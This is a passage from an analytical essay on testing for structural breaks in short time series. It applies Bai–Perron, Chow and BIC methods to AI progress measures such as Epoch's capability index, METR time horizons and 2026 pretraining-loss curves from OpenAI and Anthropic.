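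A series with m breaks consists of m + 1 stretches, each with its own trend line. A partition is one way of dividing the series into such stretches. The method has four steps:

1. Set the minimum number of results in a stretch. The usual 15% rule gives 2.25 for a series of fifteen, which rounds up to three.
2. Fit a line to every run of consecutive results that is long enough, and record its sum of squared residuals.
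3. For each number of breaks, find the partition with the smallest total.
4. Decide how many breaks the data support.

Trying every partition in step 3 is impractical for a long series. Five breaks in 200 observations can fall in about 2.5 billion ways, but the series contains only 20,100 runs of consecutive observations. Dynamic programming avoids the repetition by building long partitions from short ones. Let best(m, j) be the smallest total for the first j results with m breaks, and SSR(i+1, j) the sum for a single line through results i + 1 to j. Then

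best(m, j) = the smallest value, over all allowed i, of best(m − 1, i) + SSR(i+1, j)

Here i is the last result before the final break. The formula works because the best way to divide the first i results does not depend on what comes after them. According to Casini and Perron, looking for more than two breaks takes only slightly more computing time than looking for two.

The same independence means the method can't fit a trend that bends without jumping, because neighbouring lines would have to meet at the break and so couldn't be fitted separately. According to the manual from the software company Estima, the method can handle a change in both height and slope, or changes in height with a fixed slope, but not a change in slope alone. Fitting an acceleration without a jump therefore takes an extra coefficient at each break, and a short series has few data points from which to estimate it.

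### What extra lines cost on fifteen results

There are only 60 ways to divide fifteen results into stretches of at least three, few enough to try them all. The difficulty is that fitting the lines leaves little data to spare. Fitting two breaks means estimating six line coefficients and two break dates from fifteen results.

| Breaks | Possible partitions | Line coefficients | Degrees of freedom left for σ | Squared residuals removed if there is no break | False alarm rate with a large-sample threshold |
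|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 13 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 11 | 15% | 9% |
| 2 | 28 | 6 | 9 | 31% | 13% |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 7 | 46% | 18% |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 62% | 24% |

The last two columns apply to break dates fixed in advance and independent, normal errors. In a series with no break, fitting two breaks at arbitrary dates reduces the sum of squared residuals by 31% on average, and searching for the best dates reduces it further.

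The false alarm rates should all be 5%, but they are higher because large-sample theory treats σ as known. This error grows with every line the analyst adds. Published tables for the Bai–Perron tests allow for the search over dates, but they also rely on large-sample theory.

### Testing how many breaks there are

The analyst uses the sequential test to decide whether adding one break to a model with m breaks significantly improves the fit. They search each of the m + 1 segments for an additional break and pick the one that most reduces the sum of squared residuals. If that break is significant, they repeat the test starting from m + 1 breaks, and stop at the first result that is not significant.

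Fifteen results leave little data for the second round. If the first break leaves stretches of seven and eight results, only five positions for a second break have at least three results on each side. Even at a date fixed in advance, the second break would have to remove 49% of the remaining squared residuals to be significant. With a Bonferroni correction for the five positions, it would have to remove 64%.

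The first round can also miss two breaks that partly hide each other. Casini and Perron give the example of a series that changes and later changes back. Suppose fifteen results have no trend, and the middle five are all higher than the rest by the same amount. However high those five are, a test for one change in the average gives an F of at most about 4.3, below the threshold of 4.7 for a single fixed date. The sequential procedure would stop and report no breaks.

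Trend lines are less vulnerable to this problem because they can tilt. In the same example, allowing one break in both height and slope gives F ≈ 25, which is clearly significant, so the test would correctly detect that the series changed. But the fitted lines describe a single jump followed by a steady decline, which never happened.

Bai and Perron also proposed double-maximum tests, which compare no breaks with any number up to a chosen limit. For each m, the analyst finds the best partition and computes

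F(m) = [(SSR_one − SSR_m)/(2m)] / [SSR_m/(n − 2m − 2)]

where SSR_one is the sum for a single line and SSR_m the sum for the best partition with m breaks. The simpler version of the test takes the largest F(m). The other version first weights the values so that each number of breaks has the same p-value. Casini and Perron recommend using a double-maximum test to establish whether there are any breaks, and only then using the sequential test to count them. They consider a limit of five breaks enough for most applications.

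Five breaks are impossible here, and even a limit of four is unwise. F(4) uses an estimate of σ with only five degrees of freedom, so it is often large by chance. The threshold for the maximum must be higher to allow for this, which makes a single real break harder to detect. With fifteen results, a limit of one or two breaks makes more sense.

### Why BIC finds too many breaks

Another way to choose the number of breaks is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

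BIC = n · ln(SSR/n) + p · ln(n)

The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds a penalty for each of the p parameters. The analyst computes BIC for each number of breaks and picks the number with the lowest BIC. Each break in a trend line adds three parameters, two for the extra line and one for the break date.

With fifteen results, the charge for one break is 3 · ln(15), or about 8.1. BIC therefore prefers a break if 15 · ln(SSR_one/SSR_two) is larger than 8.1, which happens when the break removes more than 42% of the squared residuals. This is equivalent to F > 3.95. The 5% threshold for a single date fixed in advance is 3.98, almost exactly the same. **On fifteen results, choosing by BIC amounts to searching ten dates and then using the threshold for one.**

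On short series, the penalty for estimating the break date is too small to account for the search over possible dates. The next table applies the same calculation to series of other lengths, with at least three results on each side of the break.

| Results | Squared residuals a break must remove | False alarm rate at one fixed date | Bonferroni limit after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 13% | 63% |
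| 12 | 46% | 8% | 58% |
| 15 | 42% | 5% | 51% |
| 20 | 36% | 3% | 41% |
| 50 | 21% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 200 | 8% | below 0.1% | 8% |

The true false alarm rate after a search lies between the last two columns. BIC is a reasonable guide with 200 observations, where the rate cannot exceed 8%, but with fifteen the rate could be several times the usual 5%. To guarantee at most 5% with fifteen observations, an analyst would have to accept a break only if it removed at least 62% of the squared residuals (F ≈ 8.9). BIC would then have to penalize a break as more than five parameters instead of three. If the analyst forgets to count the date as a parameter, the break needs to remove only 30%, and the false alarm rate is 14% even at a single fixed date.

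BIC can go badly wrong, as it does with the ImageNet winners. With eight results and at least two in each stretch, there are six ways to place two breaks. On the log scale, the best fit has breaks in 2012 and 2015, the years of AlexNet and ResNet. These two breaks reduce the sum of squared residuals by 93%, from 0.145 to 0.010, and BIC selects them over one break or none.

This is very weak evidence for the usual history of deep learning, even though it looks like a striking confirmation. The three lines have six coefficients, which leaves two degrees of freedom for estimating σ. If the analyst had fixed both dates in advance, the p-value would be 0.13. After a Bonferroni correction for the six possible pairs of dates, it is 0.80.

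Three breaks would give an even lower BIC. They divide the eight results into four pairs, and a line fits each pair exactly, so the sum of squared residuals is zero and BIC is minus infinity. Requiring at least three results per stretch prevents this, but it also rules out two breaks, which would need at least nine results.

### Evidence from simulations

Bai and Perron tested their methods on simulated data in *Multiple Structural Change Models* (2006), because the theory until then had been purely asymptotic. According to Casini and Perron, the sequential test estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did in these simulations, though in several cases it stopped too early. Boldea and colleagues point out that the sequential test is certain to find the correct number of breaks in very long series only if the analyst makes the significance level stricter as the series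 grows. At a constant 5% level, it will sometimes add a break that isn't there.

*Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples* (Antoshin, Berg and Souto, 2008) reports that Bai and Perron's approach worked well in large samples, but that both its size and power deviated substantially in smaller ones. The paper proposes simulating new critical values each time the test is run on a sample. For most types of series, this performed substantially better "in samples with as low as 50 observations". Fifty observations is still more than three times the length of a record of fifteen results.

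If the errors are independent and normal, simulated thresholds are still exact with only fifteen results for any test whose null hypothesis is a single line, including the search for one break and the double-maximum tests.

Comparing one break with two is harder because the artificial series must contain one break, and the analyst has to choose its date and size. The first step will almost always find a large break, but it may misdate a small one, which changes how much a second break can improve the fit. The right threshold therefore depends on the first break's date and size, which the analyst can estimate only poorly from fifteen results. The analyst can try several plausible first breaks and use the highest threshold, but this further reduces the test's power.

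### Software that skips the correction

Some software applies the method to short series without any of these precautions. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that combines ten break-detection methods. Its Bai–Perron routine accepts series as short as ten observations. It uses dynamic programming to find the best dates, then compares the resulting F statistic with the ordinary F distribution, as if the dates had been chosen in advance.

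The tool's Chow routine has the same fault. By default it tests every allowed date and keeps those with an ordinary p-value below 0.05. The shortest series it accepts has twenty results, which allows fifteen tests if at least three results must fall on each side of a break. The probability of at least one false break could then be anywhere from 5% to 75%. The tool also converts a p-value of 0.03 into a "confidence" of 97%, although Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are heuristic and not calibrated probabilities.

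Requiring several methods to agree should remove some of the false breaks. Lukassen and colleagues tried the tool on seven real series of 21 to 468 observations, each with one well-documented break. The combined method found six of the seven documented breaks and reported four that matched none of them. A single method chosen automatically for each series found three and reported one that did not match. Since every series contained a break, the experiment could not measure how often the tool reports a break in a series that has none.

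The tool then asks a language model to name a historical event that explains each break. For the breaks that the combined method had dated correctly, three models named the right event in 10 of 18 attempts. False breaks near famous events are a particular danger because a model can easily find an explanation for them. For example, if a short image recognition series produced a false break in 2012, a model could attribute it to AlexNet.

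### How precisely fifteen results can date a break

Bai and Perron's method also gives confidence intervals for the break dates. The standard intervals depend on the size of the change and the scatter around the lines. Casini and Perron report that these intervals contain the true date too rarely when breaks are small. Elliott and Müller's method has more accurate coverage, but its intervals can be as long as the whole series. The usual theory also assumes that breaks become smaller as the series gets longer, which is a poor approximation for a change in a linear trend.

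How precisely a short record can date a break depends heavily on the kind of break. Consider fifteen yearly results from 2005 to 2019 with a real break between 2011 and 2012. Suppose the break is either a slope change of about 0.9σ a year or a level shift of about 3.7σ, which are about the smallest changes a Chow test could reliably detect if the analyst knew the date. If the analyst splits the series in the right place, the sum of squared residuals averages 11σ². The table shows how much a later split adds to that sum.

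| First year after the fitted break | Added by a slope change | Added by a level shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.1σ² | 8.0σ² |
| 2014 | 0.9σ² | 10.1σ² |
| 2015 | 2.4σ² | 10.5σ² |

A level shift is fairly easy to date, because even one result on the wrong side of the split lies far from the line fitted to that side. A slope change moves the first few results only slightly, so when two separate lines are fitted, splitting two years late adds only 0.9σ² to the sum of squared residuals, which is less than one typical squared residual. Splitting two years early adds about the same amount, so the search will often date a slope change that began in 2012 to 2010 or 2014.

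Larger breaks are easier to date. Doubling the slope change would quadruple every figure in its column, so a split in 2015 would add 9.4σ². But a split in 2013 would still add only about 0.5σ².

The claim that deep learning permanently sped up progress implies a change in slope. Fifteen results could support such a change in the early 2010s if it was large enough and its F statistic exceeded a simulated threshold. They could not normally show that the change began in 2012 rather than two years earlier or later. They also could not show two changes, one in 2012 and one in 2015, because the line between those breaks would be fitted to only three results.

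## The 2024 acceleration in AI capability indices

Several analyses have found that AI progress sped up in 2024, to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier rate. Moderate evidence suggests that a single straight line does not fit the whole period. The date, size and cause of the change are much less certain, and much of the apparent acceleration depends on a slow year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

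The analyses use two measures that cover more years than any single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

The other measure is the time horizon, from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

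*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth seemed faster from 2024, and OpenAI's o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). But one high result near the end of a series is not enough to tell a jump from a change in slope, and the faster period contained only seven frontier models. Kwa and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear if this is noise" and called for a formal test.

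### An alarm based on the ratio of slopes

The method behind Epoch's index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. They choose these numbers to reproduce 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks as closely as possible:

predicted score = logistic[steepness × (capability − difficulty)]

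The logistic function is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a steeper benchmark, the same gain in capability raises the score more.

To detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit a line with one break to the record-setting models, search for the best break date, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. They count a ratio above a threshold of 2 as an acceleration. On the real data, the best break date was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, on the scale they used. The ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold.

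This rule does not control the false positive rate. A significance test compares the change in slope with its standard error, but the ratio does not account for scatter or the number of results. A ratio of 1.95 would therefore be strong evidence in a long, smooth series and very weak evidence in a short, noisy one. Searching for the break date also makes large ratios more common by chance.

Ho and colleagues measured the rule's false alarm rate on artificial data. In one typical setup, they simulated 600 models over ten years and gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. When the data contained no acceleration, the rule reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed.

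Even if the rule detects every real acceleration, an alarm raises the probability that one occurred from 50% to only 72%, or from 20% to 40%. Ho and colleagues call their method "ad hoc" and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

With moderate noise, the rule detected a real doubling of the rate within two to three months. This speed is weak evidence that the rule is reliable, because a rule prone to false alarms will also tend to raise an alarm soon after a real acceleration begins.

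Noise affected the detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Increasing the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. A fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one. In an ordinary test, doubling the change in slope helps exactly as much as halving the scatter. The ratio rule probably behaves differently because a true doubling lies right on the threshold, so random error alone pushes the estimate over it about half the time.

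### An acceleration or a pause?

In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet to the scores of the 17 models that set records on its index between December 2021 and November 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the change in slope, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for this ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

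The kinked line had a better BIC score than a straight one, but BIC's penalty for added complexity is small on a series this short. Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times with replacement, and the kinked line scored better in about 80% of the samples. This measures how much the result depends on individual models. It doesn't measure how often chance would produce a kink, because every sample comes from data that already contain one.

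In a rough significance test on the published scores, adding the kink reduces the sum of squared residuals by 42%, which gives F ≈ 10 and p ≈ 0.007 for a date fixed in advance. Allowing for the search for the best date raises the p-value to about 0.04 if the errors are independent. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.5, F could be almost three times too large, and the kink would not be significant even at a fixed date.

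The result also depends on the assumption that the two lines meet. A Chow search lets the line jump as well as change slope, and it gives a very different history on the same 17 records.

| What may change | Best break date | Points a year before | Points a year after | Squared residuals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope only | April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 42% |
| Height and slope | Between March 2023 and February 2024 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 63% |

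The second fit has an F of about 11, above the Bonferroni threshold of 8.6 for 17 results and 12 candidate dates. But it contains almost no acceleration. The index rises by about 15 points a year until GPT-4, and the next record, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, comes in about 14 points below that trend. From there the index rises by 16 points a year. **The same 17 records can show a near-doubling of the rate of progress or a one-year pause, depending on whether the line may jump.**

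The pause may not be the better description. The slope before it comes from only five models, four of which came out within just over three months, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Correlated errors would weaken the evidence for this break too. But anyone who says that progress doubled in speed assumes that the slow year after GPT-4 was typical of the earlier period.

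### When did METR's series bend?

Epoch AI found a kink in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with progress about 40% faster afterwards. Other fits to METR's record-setting models put the kink in February or March 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, could explain a kink in October, but they came out too late to explain one in February or March.

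The date is sensitive to which models the analyst includes. When the kinked line is refitted thousands of times, each time without a random fifth of the models, half of the resulting dates fall between late February and early May 2024, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is January 2023 to May 2024.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because each new fit reuses 80% of the data. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the data produces only about half the true sampling spread. The estimate of October 2024 is outside the range, which also suggests that the uncertainty is larger.

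METR's series also has a better BIC with a kink than without one. An analyst can always improve the fit by bending a line towards its last point, but BIC's penalty for extra parameters is meant to account for this. A stronger objection is that the size of the penalty is arbitrary and unrelated to how plausible a kink was before seeing the data.

One alternative to BIC is to state the odds of a kink before looking at the data, and then multiply them by the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than the other. Epoch AI reports a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a kink in its capability index. Someone who started with odds of four to one against a kink would end up with a probability of 59% that there was one. But this Bayes factor is calculated from the BIC scores, so it overstates the evidence for a kink for the same reason that BIC does.

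A significance test gives a borderline result for METR's series. Epoch's data contain 15 record horizons up to November 2025. The kink in October 2024 has a p-value of about 0.03 after allowing for the search over break dates, again assuming independent errors. These records exclude GPT-3.5 because Epoch dates the version METR tested later than GPT-4. Including it at its original release date of March 2022 raises the p-value to about 0.07.

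### Judging curves by their forecasts

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted later results. The simplest was a single straight line, two allowed a break, and the other five bent upwards smoothly, with the steepest reaching infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more result to the fit and repeated the process. Extra parameters don't automatically help in this comparison, because a curve that follows the noise in past results will predict later ones badly.

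Epoch AI did this for four measures: its capability index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It prepared each series in four ways, including as a plain record series, as a list of the main releases from three companies, and as daily data that carried each record forward.

On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The general conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. But several smoothly accelerating curves forecast almost as well, so the comparison supports an acceleration but does not show that it was sudden.

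The comparison rests on few independent forecasts. The first forecast for the capability index started from June 2024, leaving fewer than four separate six-month periods before the report came out. The split into reasoning and other models also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before the first ones appeared. Epoch AI tested whether dropping single results changed the ranking of the curves, but calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

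On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. It also notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which limits the power to detect a break. Finding no acceleration on WeirdML is therefore only weak evidence that progress was steady.

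The other three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these fields, so companies can train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index rose by 14 points a year among 13 record-setting reasoning models and by 6 points a year among 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The lower figure depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out almost a year before the next model in its group, Claude 3 Opus, yet scored within 0.3 points of it. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning models improved by about 11 points a year, and the reasoning models improved 1.3 times as fast instead of 2.2 times.

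Leaving out GPT-4 is also a choice made after looking at the data, so neither ratio is very reliable. But among the nine remaining models, progress was already fast in the spring of 2024, before the first reasoning models, and it continued in models without long reasoning. This makes it less likely that reasoning models caused all of the acceleration.

The evidence that reasoning models brought a level shift is more direct, because companies released both reasoning and non-reasoning models between September 2024 and February 2025, so we can compare the two without extrapolating the old trend. At the end of that period, the trend for reasoning models was about 8 points higher, equal to seven months of progress at the faster rate.

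### A change in the tests could bend both series

Both measures could show an acceleration even if capabilities had grown steadily, because the tests that determine the scores changed along the way.

METR's shortest tasks take a person between one second and 30 seconds, while most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 completed 95% of the short tasks but 1% of the main set of longer ones, while GPT-4 completed 98% and 23%. The horizons therefore depend largely on the short tasks for early models and on the longer tasks for later models.

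If success on the longer tasks rises more steeply with capability, the same improvement in capability adds more to a late horizon than to an early one. This is plausible because a long task is a chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes all ten 60% of the time.

The capability index has a similar weakness, because many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, around the time of the supposed break. In the index, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The formula corrects for steepness only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. The new benchmarks may also favour the skills that companies were training into their new models, which would make those models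 look more capable in general than they are.

WeirdML is a single benchmark, so this change in the mix of tests does not affect it, and it shows no acceleration. We would expect this if the objection were correct, but Epoch's explanations would account for it equally well.

The timing is evidence against the objection that the switch to longer tasks caused the break in METR's series. The switch happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so any change it caused in the trend should appear by March 2023, about a year before most estimates of the break. Using the longer tasks alone, Kwa and colleagues also found that horizons doubled about every six months for models from 2023 onwards, and about every three months for models from 2024 only. Both estimates come from few models, but the short tasks cannot explain the difference between them.

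The objection is harder to dismiss for the capability index. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the overall rate of progress usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. However, random dropping leaves roughly the same mix of old and new benchmarks, and they did not report whether the break still appeared. A better check would search for the break again using only benchmarks from before 2024, although many of these are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

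### How much the agreement adds

Two independent series that both speed up in 2024 would be much stronger evidence than one, but these two are only partly independent. They use different tests and most of their record-setting models differ, but GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 set records on both. If GPT-4 was unusually good for its time, both series would be high in early 2023 and then seem to slow down, which would make later progress look like an acceleration. METR's record horizon did grow slowly after GPT-4, from 5.4 minutes in March 2023 to only 8.6 minutes by the spring of 2024.

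Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. Most of this agreement could come from the fact that both measures rise over time. The correlation between their deviations from trend matters more for judging a break. If the two series are equally noisy and this correlation is 0.8, averaging their estimates of the change in slope would reduce the standard error by only 5%, compared with 29% if the deviations were uncorrelated.

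The mathematics index adds less evidence than an independent third series would, because it draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a set of mock olympiad problems, all of which also count towards the capability index.

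## Thirteen models and one bend: OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

By one measure, OpenAI's base models have improved about seven times as fast since February 2026 as they did from 2022 until then. The change is probably too large to be chance. The results so far cannot show whether the faster pace will last, because a lasting acceleration and a one-time catch-up would have produced almost the same numbers.

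### What the loss measures

OpenAI's chief scientist released the figures in November 2026. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each actual next token in unseen text, so lower is better.

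A loss of 0.90 per token means that the model typically assigns a probability of about 41% to the actual next token. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks.

The loss is an average over every token in the text, and all models predict the same text, so luck matters less than on a benchmark with a few hundred pass-or-fail tasks. METR (2026) measured time horizons with about 230 tasks, and its confidence intervals often extended a factor of two in both directions. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. OpenAI's loss series also includes models that set no record, which avoids the bias of keeping only the best results.

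However, points can lie far from a trend line even when measurement noise is low. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, the loss was about 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.902 for o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.5 within two months of each other, but the gap between their losses is larger than a year of progress at the old rate. The gap reflects a real difference, since GPT-4.5 was a larger model. A test for a break has to treat such differences as scatter, as the ImageNet test did with the differences between yearly winners.

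### The two-segment fit

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted a trend with two straight segments and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

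At those rates, the loss fell by less than 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, then by about 0.12 in the nine months to November.

Cotra and colleagues had good reason to leave an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The other models are dated by their release, but this one could only be dated by its evaluation. Including it would mix two kinds of date and could make the recent decline look steeper than it was.

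The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than the bend, because its denominator, the old rate of 0.022, is close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Much of the old rate must therefore come from the improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and from GPT-4.5. If the old rate had been 0.011, the ratio would be 14 with the same progress since February.

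METR itself gives a range of roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. This range is not a confidence interval. The difference between the two rates, about 0.13 a year, is a more stable summary than their ratio.

### Could the bend be chance?

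A rough calculation suggests that a test could detect the bend in so short a record, with one important condition. Suppose the fit includes twelve models, three of them after the break, and σ is 0.015, about the spread among GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5. By November 2026, the new line is 0.10 below the old trend, or nearly 7σ. The estimated slope change is then about five standard errors from zero. The p-value would be below 0.001 for a break date fixed in advance, and below 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction for ten candidate dates.

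This holds only if the errors are independent, which is doubtful. Some successive models may share a base model, since GPT-4o and o1 have nearly identical losses. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.5, the p-value would rise to about 0.01 for a fixed date and 0.14 after the correction. The evidence for a break is therefore fairly strong but not overwhelming.

A change in how OpenAI measured the loss could also have bent the line. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 0.945 instead of 0.90, enough to cancel two years of progress at the old rate. This would make the loss appear to fall more slowly before 2026 than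 it did, which would exaggerate the bend. It would not explain the steep fall since February unless the tokenizer changed again.

Another objection is that recent models train on more code, which would help them predict OpenAI's codebase without making them better in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this. He measured the loss of 19 open weight models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them did not change his main result. However, each measure averaged three datasets, and individual datasets agreed less well. OpenAI used only one dataset, which it acknowledges was small.

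### A lasting faster rate or a one-time catch-up

Even if the break were certain, its cause would still be unknown. OpenAI may have found a way to permanently speed up improvement in its base models, perhaps because AI now does part of the research. Or several delayed improvements may have arrived at about the same time, in which case progress will slow down again.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for a catch-up. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use computing power that had built up in the meantime. By gw's estimate, five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually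 put at three to four months. gw does not claim that this account is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

GPT-4.5's loss partly supports the catch-up account. Mowshowitz notes that it was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The first part of the recent decline therefore only brought OpenAI back to the level it had reached in February 2025. If GPT-5.2 was near 0.90, this recovery accounts for about a fifth of the fall since the break, and new progress accounts for the rest.

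If the catch-up account is right, 2023 to 2025 was an unusually slow period, and 0.022 a year is a poor baseline. METR's fit implies an average decline of 0.04 to 0.05 a year from 2022 to November 2026, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one.

In break-test terms, a catch-up is a level shift spread over several releases. The next table shows how far the loss would fall after February 2026 in three hypothetical scenarios. The first keeps the new rate of 0.156 a year. The other two keep the old rate of 0.022 a year and add a one-time improvement of 0.10, spread evenly over six months in one and nine months in the other.

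| Total fall in loss since February 2026 | May 2026 | Aug 2026 | Nov 2026 | Feb 2027 | May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting faster rate | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.117 | 0.156 | 0.195 |
| Catch-up ending in August 2026 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.128 |
| Catch-up ending in November 2026 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.128 |

The first and last rows are identical until November 2026, so no test on the data up to then could tell them apart, even without any noise. The catch-up that ended in August differs slightly, but a straight line starting from the February level comes within about 0.02 of all three of its 2026 values. Real OpenAI models have differed by more than that within two months. **A statistical test can find this bend, but only later models can show whether it lasts.**

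According to Mowshowitz, the internal model that Cotra and colleagues left out had a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2. This is some evidence against a catch-up that had already finished, but it is consistent with one that was still going on in November.

If the new rate lasts, the loss would be 0.067 lower by May 2027 than under either catch-up scenario, a difference more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If progress after a catch-up returned to the longer-run average instead of the old rate, the difference would still be about 0.055. Two or three new base models could therefore provide strong evidence, if OpenAI measures them on the same text.

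The same question arises in METR's analysis of Anthropic's models. Growth in their scores on a version of Epoch's capability index sped up to 29 points a year. METR argued against a jump alone, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong comment, found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data quite well. The jump came with Mythos, a larger family of models. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of public ones with the same pretraining, so some of the points may not be independent.

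### Anthropic's loss curve

A second company's data can help separate the two accounts. Other companies should show a bend at the same time if pretraining methods improved faster everywhere, but not if the bend came only from OpenAI's delays.

Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The November model's loss is much lower than that of the models before it.

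The result is between the two predictions. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits a catch-up at OpenAI on top of a smaller, more general acceleration. It does not establish that there was a general acceleration, because much of the Anthropic evidence comes from a few recent models, which have the same problem as OpenAI's.

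Each company measures loss on its own code, so the values are not comparable between companies. The slopes are comparable, but they also depend on how hard the remaining code is to predict, so a 0.1 fall at Anthropic may not represent as much progress as a 0.1 fall at OpenAI.

### Why the capability indices did not bend

The Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in 2024 but shows no new break in early 2026. METR's index, the MCI, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also shows no new break in early 2026. This is surprising if a lower loss makes models more capable.

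Comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of how large the effect should have been. GPT-4.5 came out nine months later with a loss 0.028 lower, and it scored 137 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, against 127 for GPT-4o. Ivanov estimates that models with the same loss gain about 6.9 points a year from other improvements, which would account for about half of the 10-point difference. If the lower loss accounts for the remaining 5 points or so, an extra fall of 0.10 should add about 16 points, which is a year of progress at the rate since 2024. An estimate from two models could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even an 8-point gain should be noticeable in the scores.

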